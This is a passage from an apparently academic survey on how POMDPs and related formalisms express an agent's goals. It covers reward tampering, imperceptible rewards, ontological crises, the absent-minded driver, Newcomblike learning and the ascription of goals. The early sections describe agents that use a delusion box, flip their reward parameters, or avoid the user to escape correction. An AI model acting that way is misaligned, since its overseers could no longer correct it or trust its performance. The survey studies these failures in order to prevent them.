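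Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to avoid the delusion box by computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then computes utility from the hidden variables of that model, averaging over their possible values:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

where h is the history, q is the learned model and z is a history of the model's hidden states. This resembles the expected reward in a POMDP, except that the agent has to learn the model.

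In one of his examples, a hidden bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the bit. If the agent watches the bit, it can predict the value with certainty on three steps out of four and guess correctly half the time on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it uses the delusion box, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to use the box.

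The agent in this example avoids the box because it needs accurate observations to score well. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. Such an agent gains nothing from using the box, but may also lose nothing. A diamond maker that has finished its work could use the box to look at pictures of diamonds. This would be harmless if it had already made all the diamonds it could, as the designer wanted.

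### Changing the reward instead of the world

Putting the reward on hidden states doesn't help if the agent can change which states earn reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates the reward the designer intends from the reward the agent observes. It treats the delusion box as tampering with the reward function's input rather than with the function itself.

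In one example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. Two numbers, each 1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The designer wants diamonds, but the numbers initially reward rocks. They change to the intended values when the agent visits a square where the user stands. The agent can also flip either number by standing on another square.

Everitt and colleagues compare five agents:

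| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it will observe | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward by the present numbers, taking into account that new numbers would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Reward by the present numbers, ignoring that new numbers would change its later behaviour | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |
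| The intended reward, which it learns from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible and collects diamonds |
| The reward the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that this reward favours diamonds and collects them |

The first agent's reward is an ordinary Markov reward. The two numbers are part of the grid's state, so the reward depends only on the state, as in any POMDP, but it depends on the wrong part of the state. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't determine whether an agent is tampering. Someone also has to say which part of the environment counts as the reward function and how the designer meant it to change. An observer who knows only the states and rewards therefore can't tell whether the first agent is cheating or doing what its designer wanted.

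Hibbard proves that, under some assumptions, an agent that judges changes to its utility function by its current utility function will not make them. Such an agent will keep a correct goal but, as the second agent illustrates, it will also keep a mistaken one.

The fourth agent comes closest to a POMDP with a reward on hidden states, because the intended reward is hidden and the agent has beliefs about it. But the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's behaviour relates to that reward. The designer has to specify the relation, and if the designer gets it wrong, the agent may ignore a correction it should accept.

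### Learning a reward that one cannot perceive

A planner with a correct POMDP doesn't need to observe the reward, but a learner that doesn't know the model might need to. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example where learning is impossible. The agent starts in a state with a reward of 1/2 and has two actions. One always leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other always leads to a bad state with a reward of 0. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it observes the same thing whatever it does.

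If both possibilities are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to 5, whereas an agent that knew the right action would earn 9.5. The agent can't do better by gaining experience, even though it knows the reward of every state and can't make an irreversible mistake.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has seen and done, leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged. But in the example the new reward is always 1/2, so the agent appears to be doing as well as possible even though it has failed to learn something important.

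Kosoy instead restricts which rewards are allowed. Two hidden states count as the same "instrumental state" if they lead to the same probabilities of future observations under every policy. An instrumental reward function assigns rewards to instrumental states, and must be continuous and affine. Continuous means that differences in observations far enough in the future barely affect the reward. Affine means that a state equivalent to a coin toss between two others has the average of their rewards.

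Kosoy proves that these are exactly the rewards that some experiment can measure. An experiment is a policy that eventually stops, whatever the environment, together with a bounded score for the resulting record. The reward of a state is the expected score of the experiment if it starts in that state:

R(μ) = E[ r(h) ]

where μ is the instrumental state, h is the record of the experiment and r(h) is its score. For the diamond maker, the experiment could be to clear away anything the agent is holding in front of the camera and then look. A diamond in the workshop scores 1 and a picture scores 0. If the designer had chosen simply to look, the picture would score 1, so the designer still has to choose the experiment carefully.

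The agent doesn't have to run the experiment at every step. In one of Kosoy's illustrations, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter reveals the paperclips, but also makes the tools in the box move chaotically and ruin the paperclips. The reward for a state depends on what the agent would find if it opened the shutter. The agent should therefore open it occasionally to learn which controls work, and otherwise keep it closed.

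This excludes some goals that an ordinary POMDP can express. Suppose the agent launches a diamond into space and can never again find out whether it still exists. The state where the diamond survives and the state where it burns up are then the same instrumental state, and must have the same reward. Kosoy gives the similar case of a bodyguard robot that blocks a bullet with its own body to save a person. If the robot always receives the same observation after its destruction, its reward can't depend on whether the person survives. An ordinary POMDP can reward the person's survival, but it also allows rewards that no agent could learn.

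Kosoy also considers rewards that can depend on past history as well as the instrumental state. These are less useful for an observer because, for any policy and any prior beliefs, some reward of this kind makes the policy optimal.

For learning, Kosoy proves an upper bound on regret, the expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows the environment from the start. As the discount factor approaches 1, the average regret per step shrinks to zero. The result assumes no mistake is irreversible and the experiment takes a limited time on average. It also assumes the agent can see a label for the current state, though not what the label means for the reward. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight may see which are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier. Kosoy leaves the case where the state is hidden for later work.

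A related problem arises when the agent can see its reward only some of the time. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) observe that many learning algorithms explore optimistically, by assigning high values to actions whose results are uncertain. This works if bad results then lower those values. If the agent can't see the reward, it may keep choosing a bad action without looking for the information that would correct its estimate.

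### When the model changes

Besides learning about the hidden states in its model, an agent may replace the model with a better one that has different states. A goal defined in terms of the old states then has no definite meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The paper's example is an agent that should maintain a temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

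Rewards defined on observations avoid this problem, because the agent's camera and its possible images stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. If the diamond maker is rewarded for what its camera shows, its reward stays well defined however its theory of physics changes, though it is still the wrong reward. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and a signal is only a proxy for it.

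He proposes to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it translates into. A second translation goes from the old model to the new one. He looks for the pair of translations that lets the two models simulate each other as closely as possible, in their predictions about both hidden states and observations.

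In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search found this translation:

| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

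Suppose the agent is in new square 3 and moves right. The new model predicts that it will be in new square 4. To get a prediction from the old model, we first translate new square 3 into old square 2 or 3. After the move, the agent is in old square 3 or 4. The search translated old square 3 into new square 4 with a probability of 0.715, and old square 4 into new square 5. The old model therefore assigns new square 4 a probability of only about 0.36. No translation is perfect, because one corridor is longer than the other, so the search minimizes the total error.

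If the old goal was to stand at the right end, the translation gives the new square 5 a utility of 1 and every other square 0, as one would hope. Other goals turn out less neatly:

| Old goal | Old utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in the second square | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Get as far right as possible, with 1 point per square | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 |

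In the last row, a step from square 2 to square 3 is now worth half as much as a step from square 1 to square 2. If the designer wanted the agent to cover as much distance as possible, the utilities should have been 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The translation can't take this into account, because neither model includes the designer's reason for the original numbers.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same actions and observations, and the computation becomes impractical for large models. The search also found several solutions, depending on the starting point, and he reports the best of ten runs. Kosoy's rewards need no translation, because a description of an experiment applies to any model that predicts the agent's observations. Kosoy doesn't know whether de Blanc's method produces rewards of this kind.

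*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes the same difficulty for human values. People value things that exist in their own models of the world, and a machine with a different model may have nothing that corresponds to them. Suppose someone wants the spirits of their ancestors to be content, and believes that contented spirits bring good harvests. A translation between the two models based on predictions might match contented spirits with good weather, which is not what the person wanted. If the spirits don't affect anything observable, the translation has nothing to match. A POMDP lets a designer write down a reward for contented spirits, but it doesn't determine what the reward should become once the model no longer includes spirits.

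### Utility on events

Abram Demski's post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) questions whether utility has to depend on complete states of the world at all. It draws on a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which assigns both probability and utility to events, such as "there is a diamond in the workshop". If two events A and B can't both happen, their utilities must satisfy

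U(A or B) = [ P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B) ] / [ P(A) + P(B) ]

The utility of "A or B" is thus the average of the utilities of A and B, weighted by probability. An ordinary utility function on states also satisfies this equation, if the utility of an event is the average over the states in which it happens. But in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the agent doesn't need a list of states. It can keep dividing an event into smaller ones without reaching a complete description of the world.

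This makes some changes of model less disruptive. Suppose "there is a diamond" has a utility of 1, and the agent then learns to distinguish mined diamonds from synthetic ones and considers the two kinds equally likely. The original event still exists and keeps its utility, so the agent only has to assign utilities to the two new events.

The equation doesn't determine those utilities. Both could be 1, or the utility could be 2 for mined diamonds and 0 for synthetic ones. Someone who defends ordinary utility functions can reply that this leaves the hard part of the problem unsolved. The theory also doesn't help if the agent decides that an event it valued was never possible, as with the spirits.

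Defining utility on events also makes it harder to attribute a goal. Suppose that the average utility over all possibilities is 0 and every event has a utility above −2. We can multiply each event's probability by 1 + U/2 and divide the event's utility by the same factor. The new probabilities and utilities still satisfy the equation and rank all events in the same order.

| | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
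|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a diamond | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| There is no diamond | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

The agent's preferences between events therefore don't determine whether it considers a diamond 50% or 75% likely. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids this ambiguity by taking the probabilities in each lottery as given.

### Utility on histories

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI by replacing its sum of rewards with a utility function on the whole history of actions and observations. Since the history includes actions, the function can assign a utility of 0 to "held up the picture and saw a diamond" and 1 to "worked and saw a diamond".

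A utility function on histories can also reproduce a reward on hidden states, by assigning each history its expected reward. But this mixes the agent's beliefs into its goal. If the diamond maker works with its camera off, its history should have a utility of 0.9. If the designer later discovers that the machine succeeds only half the time, that utility has to change to 0.5, although the goal is still to make diamonds. In a POMDP, the designer would correct the transition probabilities and leave the reward unchanged.

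Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that what happens late enough in a history makes almost no difference to its utility. Without such a condition there may be no best policy, as in the undiscounted tiger problem, where listening longer always improves the chance of opening the safe door. Jeffrey and Bolker's approach has the same difficulty, because an agent may be able to assign a utility to every event and still have no best plan.

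Wyeth and Hutter also consider how to value histories that end. Some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers predict only the first part of a history. If we interpret this as a chance that the agent dies, the utility function has to assign a value to a history that stops. If we interpret it as ignorance about what happens next, the agent needs a rule for valuing continuations that it has no probabilities for. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, which assumes the worst possible continuation.

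Interpreting the end of the predictions as death or as ignorance can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns 1. A risky action earns 2, but each time there is a 1/2 probability that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the predictions means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, so the safe action is better. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still earns 1 per step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the risky action is better.

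Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death. They also point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. A utility on finished histories can make a sacrifice worthwhile for Kosoy's robot bodyguard, because it can assign a high value to a history that ends with the robot in front of the bullet. That value has to reflect how likely the person is to survive afterwards, which the robot will never observe.

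## Goals of an agent that forgets or is predicted

An agent that updates a belief state must remember at least its current belief. A POMDP also assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its policy. Each assumption can fail even when the agent has a simple goal, such as earning as much money as possible.

### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example of forgetting in 1997. A driver on a motorway comes to two junctions that look alike. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At each junction, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

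An agent with a memory would continue at the first junction and turn off at the second, earning 4. The forgetful driver can't follow this plan, because it requires different actions at junctions that they can't tell apart. Always turning off earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, so the driver does better by choosing at random than by always making the same choice.

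The guard who checked doors at random could always do as well with a fixed plan, because a random policy is equivalent to choosing a plan at random. The forgetful driver in effect also chooses a plan at random. With p = 2/3, they turn off at the first junction with probability 1/3, at the second with probability 2/9, and drive past both with probability 4/9. The best of these plans is worth 4, but the driver can carry it out only by chance.

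Planning from a belief can lead the driver astray. Suppose they have settled on p = 2/3 and arrive at a junction. Every trip reaches the first junction and two trips in three reach the second, so the driver might assign a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6, to being at the first. If they now choose a new probability q of continuing from here on, the expected payoff seems to be

0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q).

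This expected payoff is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for staying with 2/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every junction earns only 1 on average. The calculation assumes a fixed 0.4 probability of being at the second junction, although such a driver would reach it on only one trip in three.

The driver can avoid this mistake by reconsidering only the present action and assuming that they will continue with probability 2/3 at any other junction. Turning off is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Because the two are equal, the driver has no reason to depart from the best policy, but no reason to keep to it either. Every probability of continuing is equally good at a single junction, so choosing the best action for the present belief does not determine what that probability should be.

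### Ascribing beliefs to an agent with limited memory

McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver problem with an endless row of identical exits, where the driver succeeds by turning off at the second. A driver without memory who continues past each exit with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), so the best policy is to toss a fair coin at every exit.

No random policy can be uniquely optimal for any goal among all possible policies, but this one is the only optimal policy among those that need no memory. An observer who knows that the driver has no memory can therefore explain why the driver tosses a coin. This is an advantage over the ordinary POMDP, in which a random policy is optimal only if the agent is indifferent between the actions it might take.

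The ascribed problem explains the driver's policy as a whole, but after one step the updated belief doesn't explain what the driver does next. Once the driver has passed the first exit, value-laden filtering makes the driver certain that the next exit is the right one. With that belief, turning off 99% of the time would be much better than turning off half the time, and a driver without memory could do it. But this driver still turns off with probability one half.

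McGregor and colleagues give a condition under which this can't happen. Whenever two policies in a limited class could both have produced the same history, the class must also contain the policy that acts like the first until that history has occurred and like the second from then on. They call such a class closed under trajectory splicing. A policy that is best in such a class remains best after each update. The earlier argument for unrestricted policies still works, because the spliced policy is also in the class.

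The class of policies without memory fails the condition. A driver who tosses a fair coin at the first exit and turns off 99% of the time afterwards would have to remember passing the first exit, so this class excludes that policy. The class of all deterministic policies meets the condition, and so does the class of policies that give every action at least a 1% chance at every step. An agent with limited ability can therefore still have consistent beliefs, as long as the limit doesn't stop it from acting differently after different histories.

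The same problem can arise without randomness. In another of McGregor and colleagues' examples, a machine must press a start button and then repeat each number it receives. It has only as many memory states as there are numbers, and it needs one of them to press the button, so it can't repeat every number correctly. The best machine is deterministic, and it presses the button again whenever it receives the number it can't repeat. Once the machine has started, reserving a state for the button is no longer the best use of its memory.

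Closure under splicing is sufficient but not necessary for the best policies to update correctly. The class of policies that toss at most one coin during a run isn't closed under splicing, because a spliced policy might toss two. McGregor and colleagues assert, without a formal proof, that the best policies in this class still update correctly. After any history, some deterministic continuation is as good as any other continuation, and splicing it in never adds a coin toss.

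*Formalising the intentional stance 1* makes the stronger claim that no ascribed mental state for the absent-minded driver updates by value-laden filtering. This is too strong, because an observer can ascribe a problem in which success never occurs, so that every policy is optimal before and after every update. Less trivial ascriptions also work. Suppose that the road always leads to another exit, and that the driver has a 1/2 chance of success whenever he turns off immediately after continuing. A driver who tosses a coin forever will eventually succeed with probability 1, whatever has happened so far, so his policy remains optimal after every update. The companion paper claims only that the driver's original problem doesn't update correctly, and the calculation above supports this.

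### A world that responds to the policy

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of an agent that someone else can predict. The agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains a small sum. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts a large sum in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes such cases with a Newcomblike decision process, which is a Markov decision process except that the transition probabilities and rewards may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. The paper's practical example is a self-driving car. Careful driving may be best if other drivers don't know how the car will behave today, but if they know that it is always careful, they may cut in front of it.

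In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability q with which the agent takes only the closed box. The closed box contains 10 with probability q and is otherwise empty, and the open box always contains 5. Taking one box is therefore worth 10q on average and taking both is worth 10q + 5. The expected reward of the whole policy is

q · 10q + (1 − q)(10q + 5) = 5 + 5q.

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. Yet the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. The Bellman equation fails here because it requires the value of the best policy to equal the value of the best action under that policy. The best policy is worth 10, but the best action under it is to take both boxes, which would earn 15.

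This difficulty arises when the prediction depends on the probabilities in the policy and the agent then draws its action independently of the prediction. If the predictor instead predicts the action itself, and is right 90% of the time whatever the agent does, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can describe this version.

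### Where learning leads

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the future reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner takes one box 90% of the time. Taking one box then earns 9 on average and taking both earns 14, so the learner takes both more often. When it takes one box only 10% of the time, the averages are 1 and 6, so taking both still earns 5 more.

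"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that if a learner that chooses actions by their estimated value settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, which means that every action it sometimes takes is optimal given the policy itself. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates. A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but it may not be the best policy, and the learner may never reach it.

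| Problem | Best policy | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always take one box (10) | Always take both (5) |
| Coordination: matching on A earns 2 and on B earns 1, against an opponent with the same policy | Always A (2) | Always A (2); always B (1); A with probability 1/3 (0.67) |
| Death in Damascus: the agent earns 10 by choosing a different city from Death, who predicts its policy | Each city with probability 1/2 (5) | The same |
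| Rock-paper-scissors: a win earns 1 and a loss −10, against an opponent with the same policy | Always the same move (0) | Each move with probability 1/3 (−3) |

In Death in Damascus, the best policy is the only ratifiable one, but some learners can't settle on it. An ε-greedy learner takes the action that looks best, apart from occasional random exploration, so it never gives the two cities equal probability. If it favours Damascus, Death will usually be there, and Aleppo starts to look better. A softmax learner can do better because it gives every action some probability and favours the better-looking actions more strongly over time. Bell and colleagues found that, in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo earns 5, softmax learners reliably settled on the best policy if this preference strengthened slowly enough.

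That version is closely related to the absent-minded driver problem. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability q, its expected reward is 20q − 15q², exactly five times the driver's payoff with q in place of p. In both problems, the only ratifiable policy is to choose one action with probability 2/3. Nobody predicts the driver's choice, but the payoff of an action at one junction depends on what the same policy does at the other. Bell and colleagues mention that imperfect memory and Newcomblike problems are closely related, and these two problems are an example.

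The rock-paper-scissors learner is worse off. It would do best to play the same move forever and draw every game. But if it usually plays rock, its opponent does too, so paper looks better. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, the learners kept switching from one favourite move to another, and ε-greedy learners took longer and longer to switch. They conjecture that neither ε-greedy nor softmax learners ever settle in this game. They prove that softmax learners almost surely never settle in another problem, constructed for the purpose, with three actions. That problem's only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often, and a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it.

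A learner can avoid some of these results by exploring less. If it never tries taking both boxes, it may settle on taking one, because it no longer needs accurate estimates for actions it doesn't take. But this depends on luck and isn't always enough. In another of Bell and colleagues' problems, the best policy takes one action with probability 0.505 and the other with probability 0.495, although the first always earns 1 more. A learner that keeps taking both actions will learn that the first earns more and abandon the policy.

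Whether taking both boxes is a mistake depends on how one judges a choice. Bell and colleagues call a policy optimal if it has the highest expected reward, given how the world responds to that policy. Causal decision theorists reply that the contents of the boxes are already settled when the agent acts, so taking both is rational. Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational decision has to be ratifiable. The learning results don't resolve these disputes, but they show that a common kind of learner tends to act as causal decision theorists recommend, even when another policy would earn more reward.

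### Whether the reward survives

The two sides in Newcomb's problem both prefer a payoff of 15 to 10 and 10 to 5, and disagree only about what to do. A defender of POMDPs could therefore argue that the reward part of the formalism can stay the same and only its account of choice has to change.

This is right about the absent-minded driver. The payoffs depend only on the junction and the action, and an ordinary POMDP describes the road correctly. The driver only has to compare whole policies by their expected reward from the start of the drive, instead of choosing actions by belief.

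Newcomb's problem requires changing the model of the environment as well as the account of choice, because the probability that the closed box is full depends on the policy. Bell and colleagues let the reward depend on the policy too, but we can remove that dependence by including the box's contents in the hidden state. The reward then depends only on the state and the action, as in any POMDP. It is 10 or 15 if the box is full and 0 or 5 if it is empty.

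| | Reward | Model of the environment | Choosing the best action for the present belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent-minded driver | Works | Works | Fails, because the driver can't hold the belief that the plan requires |
| Newcomb's problem | Works, if the hidden state includes the box's contents | Fails, because the contents depend on the policy | Fails, because the best policy doesn't take the best action |

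*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) shows that these two changes are enough for a simple case. The agent compares whole policies instead of single actions, using a fixed table of rewards. The closed box may contain 10, and the open box contains 1. If the predictor has accuracy α, a higher probability of taking one box increases the expected reward when 20α > 11, that is, when α is above 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

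Their approach, infra-Bayesianism, judges each policy by its worst case over a set of hypotheses. That made no difference in this test, because the agent knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The test therefore supports comparing whole policies, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn to do so in a Newcomblike environment. Bell and colleagues suggest learning to predict the reward of a whole policy, but say it remains to be seen how practical this is.

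A designer could return to an ordinary Markov decision process by treating the choice of a policy as a single action at the start and having the state record that choice. In Newcomb's problem, choosing the policy "take one box" would then earn a reward of 10. But the agent would have to stick to the policy it chose, and the designer would lose the main advantage of the Bellman equation, that it breaks a long problem into small choices.

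Some rewards that depend on the policy can't be explained by hidden events such as a prediction. The guard who wants to be unpredictable for its own sake, for example, cares about the probabilities themselves. In a Newcomblike decision process, a designer can express this goal by rewarding each action a with −ln π(a), where π(a) is the probability that the policy assigns to a. The average reward is then the entropy of the policy, as in regularised reinforcement learning. The policy is part of the goal here, even though the reward has the same form as one that depends on a predictor. A different account of choice would not let an ordinary POMDP express this goal, because the POMDP's rewards would still depend only on states and actions.

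The reward itself can also depend on a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent's behaviour then depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate expected utility. Suppose the overseer of an agent in Newcomb's problem can't look inside the closed box. An overseer who treats the box's contents as independent of the action will score taking both boxes 5 higher than taking one. An overseer who treats the action as evidence about the contents, because the prediction is probably accurate, will score taking one box at about 10 and taking both at about 5. Both overseers value the money equally, but they reward the agent differently. The defender's reply therefore applies to the underlying payoffs, but not always to the reward that trains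 the agent.

If the world can respond to an agent's policy, a designer can also reward what the agent would do in situations that never arise, which isn't possible with an ordinary reward. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) considers environments that can simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour. A designer who cares how a system would act in an emergency could reward it for acting well in a simulated one.

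An observer can usually still use an ordinary POMDP, but may ascribe the wrong beliefs to the agent. Suppose a machine always takes one box because it has compared whole policies. An observer can describe its behaviour as optimal for an agent that believes its action causes the closed box to be full, or for one that doesn't want the money in the open box. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, but neither includes the machine's actual reason, which is that the predictor responds to its policy.

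## The doorstop and other systems that are too easily called agents

A doorstop holds a door open without sensing or deciding anything. An observer can still interpret it as an agent that wants the door open and has a model of its surroundings. This follows from a theorem by Virgo and colleagues, who accept the result but doubt that anyone should take the doorstop's model seriously. If a definition of goals applies even to a doorstop, we may learn very little from finding that it applies to some other system.

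The theorem revises a 1970 claim by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They used "model" to mean something that behaves like a simplified copy of what it regulates. Virgo and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's proof covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Researchers in artificial life have also built many machines that do their job with no apparent model. The newer theorem concerns beliefs that an observer ascribes to the regulator.

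### Goals as sets of good states

In this theorem, the machine and its environment are deterministic. The goal is a set G of good combinations of a machine state and an environment state. The machine is a good regulator if, from at least one starting combination, it and its environment never leave G. To show this, the observer looks for a regulating set R, a non-empty subset of G that the two never leave once they are in it.

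Suppose a room should stay between 19 and 23 degrees. Its temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees or below, turns it off at 22 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, it goes to 21, 22, 21 and back to 20. The four combinations of temperature and heater setting in this cycle form a regulating set, with the heater on at 20 and 21 degrees as the room warms and off at 22 and 21 as it cools.

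The observer can infer the thermostat's beliefs from this set. When the heater is on, the thermostat believes that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and when it is off, at 21 or 22. These beliefs involve no probabilities, but they update consistently. With the heater on, a room at 20 or 21 degrees must go to 21 or 22. If the thermostat senses 22, it turns the heater off, which stands for the belief "21 or 22". If it senses 21, it leaves the heater on, so its belief is again "20 or 21", even though the sensor has ruled out 20. Virgo and colleagues allow a machine to forget like this, as long as its new belief includes every possibility that its old belief and its sensor leave open.

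They prove that a machine is a good regulator, with a given G and R, exactly when the beliefs read off R update consistently and include only good states. The proof is short because the two conditions are equivalent. If the machine and the environment never leave R, every state the machine believes possible leads to another that it will then believe possible. The beliefs are not unique. The largest regulating set for this thermostat also includes 19 and 22 degrees with the heater on, and 20 and 23 with it off. With that set, the heater being on stands for the vaguer belief that the temperature is somewhere from 19 to 22 degrees.

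Because G consists of combinations, the goal can also concern the machine itself. A lizard might have to keep its body between 30 and 38 degrees, whatever its surroundings are like. If it lies still at 31 degrees, its body will stay within this range on a warm rock but not on a cold one. The regulating set therefore includes this state of the lizard only in combination with a warm rock. The observer interprets lying still at 31 degrees as a belief that the rock is warm, so the lizard's model is about its surroundings even though its goal is about its body.

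A POMDP can express the same goal if its hidden states include the lizard's body, so that only the lizard's nervous system counts as the agent. Discounting causes no problem in a deterministic world, because with a reward of −1 for every step outside the good set, a machine that never leaves the set scores 0 and any other machine scores less.

The doorstop has only one state, one input and one output. Its regulating set contains the states of the surroundings in which the door is open and will stay open. The observer therefore ascribes to the doorstop the single belief that the surroundings are in one of those states. This belief never has to change, because if it is true now, it will be true at the next step.

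Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. The ascribed model may be very complicated, but the belief doesn't depend on anything that happens inside the doorstop. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose ascribed beliefs change with each clue. They say the detective is more "intertwined" with the environment than the doorstop, but they offer no measure of this. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators should always start by building a model.

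### A POMDP for every machine

An interpretation can be trivial even if the ascribed beliefs change, as the doorstop's do not. Biehl and Virgo's definition is stricter than the one for regulators, since it requires Bayesian beliefs and optimal outputs, but an observer can satisfy it just as easily with beliefs that change.

Consider the three-state controller that solves Sondik's marketing problem but has no consistent interpretation in terms of that problem. In each of its states, X, Y and Z, it takes a fixed action, and each input leads to a fixed next state. An observer can invent a different POMDP for it:

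- The hidden states are copies of X, Y and Z.
- The two inputs are equally likely at each step, and the hidden state changes just as the controller's state does.
- The actions have no effect on the hidden state or the inputs.
- The reward is 1 for the action that the controller takes in the matching state, and 0 for the other action.

The interpretation map ascribes to the controller a belief that gives the matching hidden state probability 1. Suppose the controller is in X and input 2 takes it to Y. On the left-hand side of the consistency equation, the hidden state moves from X to Y with probability 1/2. This move always produces input 2, because input 1 leads only to Z, so the product is 1/2. On the right-hand side, the ascribed probability of Y is 1 and the probability of input 2 is 1/2, so the product is also 1/2. The other cases work in the same way. The controller's behaviour is also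 the only optimal one, whatever the discount factor. Its actions can't affect the future, so the best it can do is earn 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would earn less.

This recipe works for any machine with deterministic updates and finitely many inputs. In some machines, the new state doesn't reveal which input led to it, so the probability of an input must depend on the old hidden state as well as the new one. Kaelbling and colleagues' form of the POMDP doesn't allow this, but an even simpler recipe fits that form. The observer can ascribe to the machine the belief that the same input arrives at every step. The consistency equation then imposes no constraint after any other input, because the ascribed belief gives that input probability zero.

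The first recipe describes the controller as always knowing the state of the world and always wanting to do exactly what it does. Unlike the doorstop's beliefs, the controller's beliefs change with its inputs, but they are only about a copy of the controller. An observer has to know how the controller works before writing down this POMDP, and learns nothing more from it.

The definition excludes some random machines, such as one that has more than one output and can jump from any state to any other on any input. But it counts every deterministic machine as an agent, however aimless.

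### Unique optimality

The problem also arises outside POMDPs. McGregor and colleagues prove a similar result for teleo-environments, in which the goal is to succeed at least once. A policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. A random policy can't be the only optimal one because, as with the guard who checks doors at random, some deterministic policy does at least as well.

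For a deterministic policy, the observer can assume that the system must act exactly as it does or lose any further chance of success. In one such teleo-environment, inputs are random and success occurs with probability 1/2 at each step, as long as every action so far has matched the policy. The policy then succeeds at some point with probability 1. A policy that first departs from it on the eleventh step succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.999.

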